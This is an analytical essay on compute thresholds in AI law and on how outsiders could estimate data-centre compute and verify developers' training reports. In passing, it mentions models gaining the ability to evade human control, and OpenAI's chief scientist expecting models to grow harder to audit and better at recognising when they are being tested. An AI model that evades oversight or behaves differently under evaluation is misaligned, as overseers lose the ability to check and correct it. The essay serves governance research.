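President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

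| Instrument | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
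| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ operations | Follow export rules for "controlled models" | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Adopt safety plans and safeguards | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

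Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models that cross the EU's threshold, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities don't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

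The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for such decisions concerns compute. In practice, then, the threshold mostly determines who has to make the case, since the company has to argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't belong in the category and the Commission has to argue that a smaller one does.

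### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the EU's threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". Consistent with this, the law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the rule, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art".

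The US threshold was meant to be above the state of the art. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler, placed the mid-2024 frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the US executive order covered only models beyond it. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model trained with enough compute to fall under the order.

There was reason to look beyond existing models because new abilities can appear with little warning, and the executive order was meant to address dangerous ones, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control. For example, the early models OpenAI built while developing GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who waits for a dangerous ability to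 appear will miss the first model that has it.

The thresholds are close to the largest training runs of 2023, as we would expect if they mark the frontier of their day. GPT-4 was the largest known model when Biden signed the order. By the time EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, Google had announced Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

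| Threshold | Largest known run when it was set | Threshold compared with that run | Threshold compared with Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, 10²⁶ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 times as large | One fifth |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | One fifth | One fiftieth |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American threshold of 10²⁶ are both far below any estimate for superintelligence. Epoch AI's central estimate for transformative AI, with 2023 algorithms, is 10³² FLOP, which is ten million times the EU threshold and a million times the American one. Superintelligence might need even more. At least one model had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP when California and New York adopted that threshold.

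The legal thresholds don't seem to indicate how near superintelligence is. A model that crosses one has used about as much compute as the best models of 2023, or a few times more.

### Has the EU kept its figure up to date?

To stay at one fifth of the largest known run, the EU's threshold would have to rise to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also the figure in the proposal that Ansari cites. (A threshold five times above the largest run, like the original American one, would now be about 2.5 × 10²⁷.)

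In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

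EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Part of the difficulty may be that the law names two developments that could call for a new threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms could be a reason to lower it. Frequent changes would also make it harder for companies to know in advance which rules will apply to a model they are about to train.

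### Thresholds meant to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it can be done safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4's training in 2022 used about 21 times the proposed limit, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 used seven times as much.

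If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a hundred million times too small even for transformative AI. The limit makes more sense as a safety margin. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year from its 2023 level, the margin would last eight years, until 2031. If Epoch AI's estimate is also a thousand times too high, it would last only until 2028. With a threefold annual fall and no error in the estimate, it would last almost 17 years. Taking this uncertainty seriously makes the limit look less strict than it does under the central estimate alone. Its drawback is that it would prohibit training many models that companies already sell and that have not caused a catastrophe.

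The "Pause Button" white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doesn't propose a figure of its own. It gives two examples from other regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster of chips. The second figure is useful because a regulator can apply it before any training starts. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, running at 30% of that speed, needs about 39 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP:

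10²⁶ FLOP / (0.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

It would reach 10²⁵ in four days. About 40,000 of the Nvidia processors that Microsoft used would make up such a cluster.

The white paper considers other measures, such as how fast chips can fetch data from memory or exchange it with each other. These affect what a cluster can train, but they are too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger, so the paper leaves them for follow-up investigations. It also proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using a broad set of tests to judge how far the compute requirement has fallen.

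The white paper's weak point is that it takes its examples from rules with a different purpose. Regulators use 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models to examine more closely. A pause starting at that figure would stop training runs less than half the size of GPT-4's. There may be a case for that, as in MIRI's draft, but it would have to be based on how much margin is needed.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

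In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. They forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Their forecast starts from the total compute that developers use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, and 30% from 2027 onward, and they divide this amount among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large consistently received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. Since each of these models also used ten times as much, the number of models in each group was about the same.

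A fixed threshold covers more new models each year as the largest training runs grow. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold band of compute. If the largest run uses ten times the threshold, 15 new models a year exceed it, and that number rises to about 30 once the largest run reaches a hundred times the threshold.

The forecast is rough. It may undercount models because its database includes only notable ones and so misses some, especially small ones. It may also include models that are available only in China, which neither the EU nor the US would regulate. Still, its figure for 10²⁶ FLOP roughly agrees with Epoch AI's projection. There seems to be no reliable count for 2026, though Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

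Crossing a compute threshold is a much weaker warning when many models do it. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was news because nobody had trained a model that large before. On the median forecast, between April 2025 and the end of 2028, another model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP every ten days on average, and another will pass 10²⁶ every 17 days. Most of them will be similar to models that people already use.

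Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would meet this definition, with no clear upward trend. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would include Grok-3 but exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also uses a moving definition, but bases it on performance instead of compute, counting a system as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best.

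A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But it would be useless as a sign of approaching superintelligence, because it would pick out about 15 models a year whether the best of them were harmless or close to superintelligence.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can justify duties that are light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model, but that heavier or permanent duties need a better measure. They therefore recommend using compute to choose which models to examine, and the results of the examination to decide what the developer has to do. A company should be allowed to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

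Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The number of users is easy to check and identifies the platforms where harm would matter most, though it doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

Compute thresholds also exclude small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the final run and assuming cheap chip rental. A company that can afford such a run can probably afford to test its model. They expect the compute a dollar buys to double roughly every two years, so this advantage would shrink over time. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than $2 million by 2028.

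Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends these thresholds against critics who would rather measure dangerous abilities directly. According to the article, a model's restrictions should depend on its abilities, but without some threshold, a regulator would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that almost certainly aren't dangerous. Alternatives to compute have their own problems, such as that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, when it may be too late.

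The article suggests setting the threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. The plan was sensible when it appeared, but GPT-5 did not bring the expected hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4, so a threshold based on that increase could have missed it.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She argued that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in Ansari).

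Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, argues that compute doesn't determine ability, because better data, better architectures and later training can improve a model with little extra compute. For example, in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a program that recognised cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

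Second, a model's risk depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it, as well as its ability. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the ones doctors use for low birth weight, where good evidence connects the measurement directly to the harm. It also worries that developers will design models to stay just below a compute threshold, and that attention will shift away from the harm smaller models already do. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

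Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. The company points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, but this compares size, not compute. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that comes to 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. Llama is still an exception to the rule, but a much less dramatic one than the parameter counts suggest.

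Heim and Koessler accept more of Hooker's argument than one might expect. They describe a chain in which compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability and ability predicts risk, with some error at each step. These errors add up. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. (The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has measured the last step.) Their reply is that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. A law that uses compute only to decide which models to examine can tolerate a weak correlation, as long as few dangerous models are below the threshold.

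That condition is harder to meet now than in 2024. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. They thought improvements made after pre-training were worth at most a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute, and were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. On some tests, reasoning training has since exceeded that range, giving OpenAI's o1 a gain worth roughly 260 times the compute. Hooker was right that the relationship was changing quickly, even if compute is still a reasonable way to find the models most worth testing.

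*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advises lawmakers not to rely on compute alone. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with tests of ability or with the number of users. SB 53 instead combines compute with revenue, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Adding a revenue threshold is reasonable for a law about widely used products, but it could make superintelligence harder to spot. A company that raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence and sold nothing in the meantime would face lighter duties than one that sold chatbots.

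### What counts towards the total

Laws and researchers differ on what counts as training compute. The EU counts pre-training, later training and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because scaling laws describe its effects, later training usually took only about 1% as much compute, and developers often retrain the same model many times. SB 1047 fell between these approaches. It would have treated an adapted model as a new one, with its own duties for the developer, if the adaptation used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

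Whether a threshold counts training after pre-training made little difference when that later training used little compute. It matters now because the two stages are becoming similar in the compute they use. Microsoft used 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train MAI-Base-1, which is below the EU's threshold. If its reinforcement learning used half as much compute as pre-training, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

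None of the thresholds counts inference, the compute used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, the executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that all three base their duties on training alone. The American state laws do the same. According to Ansari, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The smaller model would still be below every threshold in force.

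Adding inference to the total is difficult because training compute is a fixed property of a model, while inference compute depends on the user. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a revised threshold would have to apply to each way of using a model, and a developer can't know all of these in advance. One customer might run a model for a few seconds on a question, while another might run the same model on it for a month.

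A small model can gain only so much from this. The same paper notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it. Developers have to do research to find methods that turn extra compute into better answers. A regulator who wanted to account for inference would therefore have to track those methods as well as FLOP.

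## Could outsiders see the compute in time?

Outsiders can often see a very large data centre a year or more before it is finished, and can usually estimate its power capacity to within a factor of 1.4. They can't see what the chips inside are doing, because the building would look the same whether a developer used most of it for one huge training run or for answering customers' questions. The table lists the steps from chips to a training run, with rough lead times.

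| Stage | Who can observe it | Time until the chips can run | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts for computing capacity | Investors and readers of company filings | 12 to 18 months or more | Some contracts are conditional |
| Chip production and sale | Chipmakers, governments, analysts with sales data | About three months from sale | Smuggling |
| Construction | Anyone with satellite images | Four months to three years | Unfamiliar cooling equipment |
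| Power supply | Utilities and permit offices | Four years or more for a new grid connection | Plans change |
| Finished cluster | The owner, and outsiders roughly | None | Which chips are inside |
| Training run | The developer and sometimes its cloud provider | None | Outsiders may learn nothing until release, if then |

### Following the chips

New chips are probably the easiest part of the chain to track. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. A government with access to their records could count nearly every new chip.

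Chips are much harder to follow after they are sold. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade records don't prove it.

Sales also give little warning if, as Epoch AI assumes, chips start work about three months after a company buys them. Contracts come earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of the company's agreements of up to $807 billion over the coming decade. These figures show that Anthropic expects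 to need far more compute, but the filing doesn't give the equivalent in gigawatts or numbers of chips.

### Finding and measuring a data centre

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them, starting from news reports, company announcements and other databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

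The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, because it has to remove the heat they produce. Researchers count the units and measure the fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW using standard conversions.

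Other estimates are less accurate. The method could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how hard the owner runs the fans, but Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside.

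Permits help because they describe buildings that don't exist yet. Backup generators burn diesel, so companies normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the planned generators. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But companies change their plans, and not every local government puts its permits online.

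Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, although clouds can hide the site. Sharper images are available only sporadically. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

The database's coverage has grown quickly. It included about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. By December 2026, Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably at sites below 100 MW, which are easier to miss. A commercial firm, SemiAnalysis, also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies and doesn't make it public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale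 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Power as an early sign

Securing power for a data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts can take years. In 2022, connecting a large data centre to the American grid took 12 to 18 months, and Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* says it now takes four years or more. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. A utility can therefore know about a project well before satellites can photograph it.

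Developers increasingly avoid this wait by generating their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021. The largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts with off-grid power. Outsiders get less warning from the grid as a result, but gas turbines also need air-quality permits and are visible from above.

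An announced campus is weaker evidence than a finished one. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, which limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years.

### How fast the largest clusters have grown

The best historical data come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They used web searches, company announcements and public rankings to list about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the fastest system at the time. They measured growth by fitting trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

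The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs nearly doubled. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Pilz and colleagues think power is the most likely obstacle to this growth.

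Their list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. But it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, so it is probably a better guide to how fast the largest systems are growing than to how much compute exists.

Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year. In March 2025, the leading site was Colossus in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Fifteen months later, the company's Colossus 2 had about 5.6 times as much capacity, compared with about 3.1 times under the earlier trend.

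### From 946 megawatts to FLOP

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it as the second largest AI data centre as of November 2026, behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Much of the evidence for the 946 MW came from the owner. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX described three groups of chips that draw about 210, 220 and at least 400 MW, or 830 MW in total. Epoch AI added its usual 14% for other computing equipment to reach 946 MW. It then checked the site from outside and found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW.

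Epoch AI estimates that the chips can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at their peak, or about 2.33 × 10¹² for each watt. This assumes 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch thinks most frontier training runs use. At 30% of peak speed, the whole site could supply in 100 days

(946 × 10⁶ W) × (2.33 × 10¹² FLOP/s per W) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 11 times the training compute of Grok 4. The site would pass the American legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 42 hours.

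Utilisation is at least as uncertain as power. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%, while *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes between 15% and 35% for pre-training on an older chip.

| What varies | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT power, by a factor of 1.4 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation, from 15% to 40% | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
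| Both together | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

The combined range is about fivefold, and it would be wider for an observer who didn't know how the developer was using the chips. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the central estimate. Reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the bottom of one range that Denain and Wu give, would reduce the central estimate to about 10²⁷.

Estimating compute from power use also requires knowing the type of chip. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and uses 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. It has only 40% as much computing capacity per watt as Colossus 2. Someone who measured a site's power use perfectly but mistook Huawei's chips for Nvidia's would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

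All these errors are small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute superintelligence needs, so outsiders can measure a large site's capacity well enough to be useful.

### What the chips are used for

The calculation gives the compute that Colossus 2 could supply if one developer used all of it for a single training run. But Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users, and doesn't say how they divide the site. Such arrangements are often secret. According to a May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, frontier laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute.

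Even when one developer has a cluster to itself, the final training run may need only a small part of it. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. If that ratio holds for Colossus 2, the corresponding training run would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 4.

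The best-known breakdown of a developer's compute is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports of documents shown to investors suggest that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

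The central estimate is that OpenAI spent about $500 million training all the models it released, which is a tenth of its spending on research and training compute and about 7% of its total compute spending. The rest of the research money went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

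Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, using their stock-market listing documents. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They warn that spending isn't the same as FLOP. Chips sit idle more during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

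Anthropic's 2026 filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, but if Anthropic divides its research compute as the other three companies did, final runs take between 6% and 15% of its total.

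Anthropic can also change how it divides its compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among different uses. If a developer that normally uses 10% of its chips for a final run used 50% instead, the run could be five times as large without any construction. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would take 16 months to grow fivefold.

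### Checking what developers report

Only the developer, and sometimes the company that rents it the chips, can say directly how large a training run was. Legal reporting duties rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU, Britain, nor the United States under Biden's executive order had set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Ansari also rated how ready various checks were in April 2026.

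| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud billing records | Chip types and hours used | Usable now | Each provider has only its own records |
| Automatic classification of workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if customers cooperate | Untested against deliberate evasion |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | Customers can divide work between providers |
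| Power monitoring | Rough amount of computing | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Counters on chips | FLOP performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Cloud records are the most practical option today. Providers already record chip-hours to bill customers, and one proposal would have them issue warnings as a customer approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. With 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 47 million H100-hours, which is hard to overlook if it all appears in one account. But this method doesn't work for a developer that trains in its own data centre.

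Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but that may still produce many false alarms. If 20 out of 1,000 jobs are AI training and a classifier is 95% accurate on both training and other jobs, it will correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others.

Counters built into the chips would give much better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations to help engineers find faults, and governments could adapt these counters fairly cheaply. However, the chip's control software can access them, and Nvidia didn't design them to resist tampering. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites. If work had started in April 2026, such chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

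Ansari thinks the aim should be chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. Inspectors would also need access, but Barnett thinks some states might refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Barnett also thinks that if nobody trusted the monitoring, states might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it.

Small sites and training runs split across several locations are harder to detect than one large campus. Pilz and colleagues think developers may split their runs anyway, because a single location may not have enough power. A gigawatt of computing would be harder to hide in most countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about half of France's generating capacity, so 1 GW is nearly 2% of it.

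### How much warning does construction give?

Outsiders can reasonably expect one to two years of warning for the largest sites, but it can be much less. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the typical build time for a very large data centre, but reports that the original Colossus took only 122 days. At Colossus 2, workers started clearing land in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October, and the site reached 946 MW the following June.

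Observers can already see larger sites coming. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, more than three times what Colossus 2 had in mid-2026. The dates are uncertain, though. In its article on lead times, Epoch expected Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but in its November 2026 ranking it expects 1.6 GW in 2028.

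This is enough time for a government to ask a company what it plans to do with a new site, or to prepare to examine the models trained there. There is probably not enough time to develop and install the secure counters the government would need to check the company's answers.

Construction is much less useful as a warning of superintelligence. Companies have an ordinary reason to build, which is to meet customer demand. Anthropic, for example, says its customers want more compute than it can supply. The record for the largest site also changes hands every few months, so a new record is not unusual. If better software on existing chips accelerates AI research, there may be no construction to see.

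Even if outsiders knew a site's exact capacity, they couldn't tell how long it would take to train transformative AI, because that also depends on how much algorithms have improved, which satellite images can't show. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 would take about 4,800 years to perform 10³² FLOP, Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI with 2023 algorithms. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year since then, it would take about 180 years, and if it has fallen tenfold a year, about five.

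A developer's computing capacity limits the runs it can have completed. If its largest cluster can supply at most 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, the developer can't have completed a run of 10³⁰ FLOP there in that time. This could somewhat reassure outsiders who believe superintelligence needs at least 10³⁰ FLOP with current algorithms, provided they have found all the developer's large sites. It wouldn't reassure outsiders who think 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough.

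## Would other measures give better warning?

By late 2026, AI companies and independent evaluators were also tracking how well models predict text, how long a task they can finish, and how much AI research they already do. The first two follow ability more closely than compute does. But they give less warning than a data centre under construction, and nobody knows what value of any of these measures would indicate superintelligence.

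### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, a figure AI companies usually keep secret. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants other developers to publish theirs so that the industry can compare models by one number and agree on limits.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
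| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The third column is e^(−log-perplexity), a geometric average over all tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. It rises by only about 13 percentage points over the whole table.

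OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says groundbreaking results started to appear once it switched to the model at 0.76. The last row extrapolates from recent progress. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear there, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. They might, for example, need a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He expects models to become harder to audit as loss falls, and better at recognising when someone is testing them. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he set no first limit or date. In a separate statement, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but would use it alongside other evaluations.

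### Why loss could work better than a FLOP count

A developer can lower a model's loss with more compute or with better pre-training methods, so loss reflects both. A FLOP threshold has to fall each year as algorithms improve, while a limit on loss could stay where it is. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee's personal view that perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

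Loss also gives some warning. A developer can predict the loss of a large training run from smaller runs, check the actual loss during the run, and stop if it reaches the limit. Most ability tests need a finished model.

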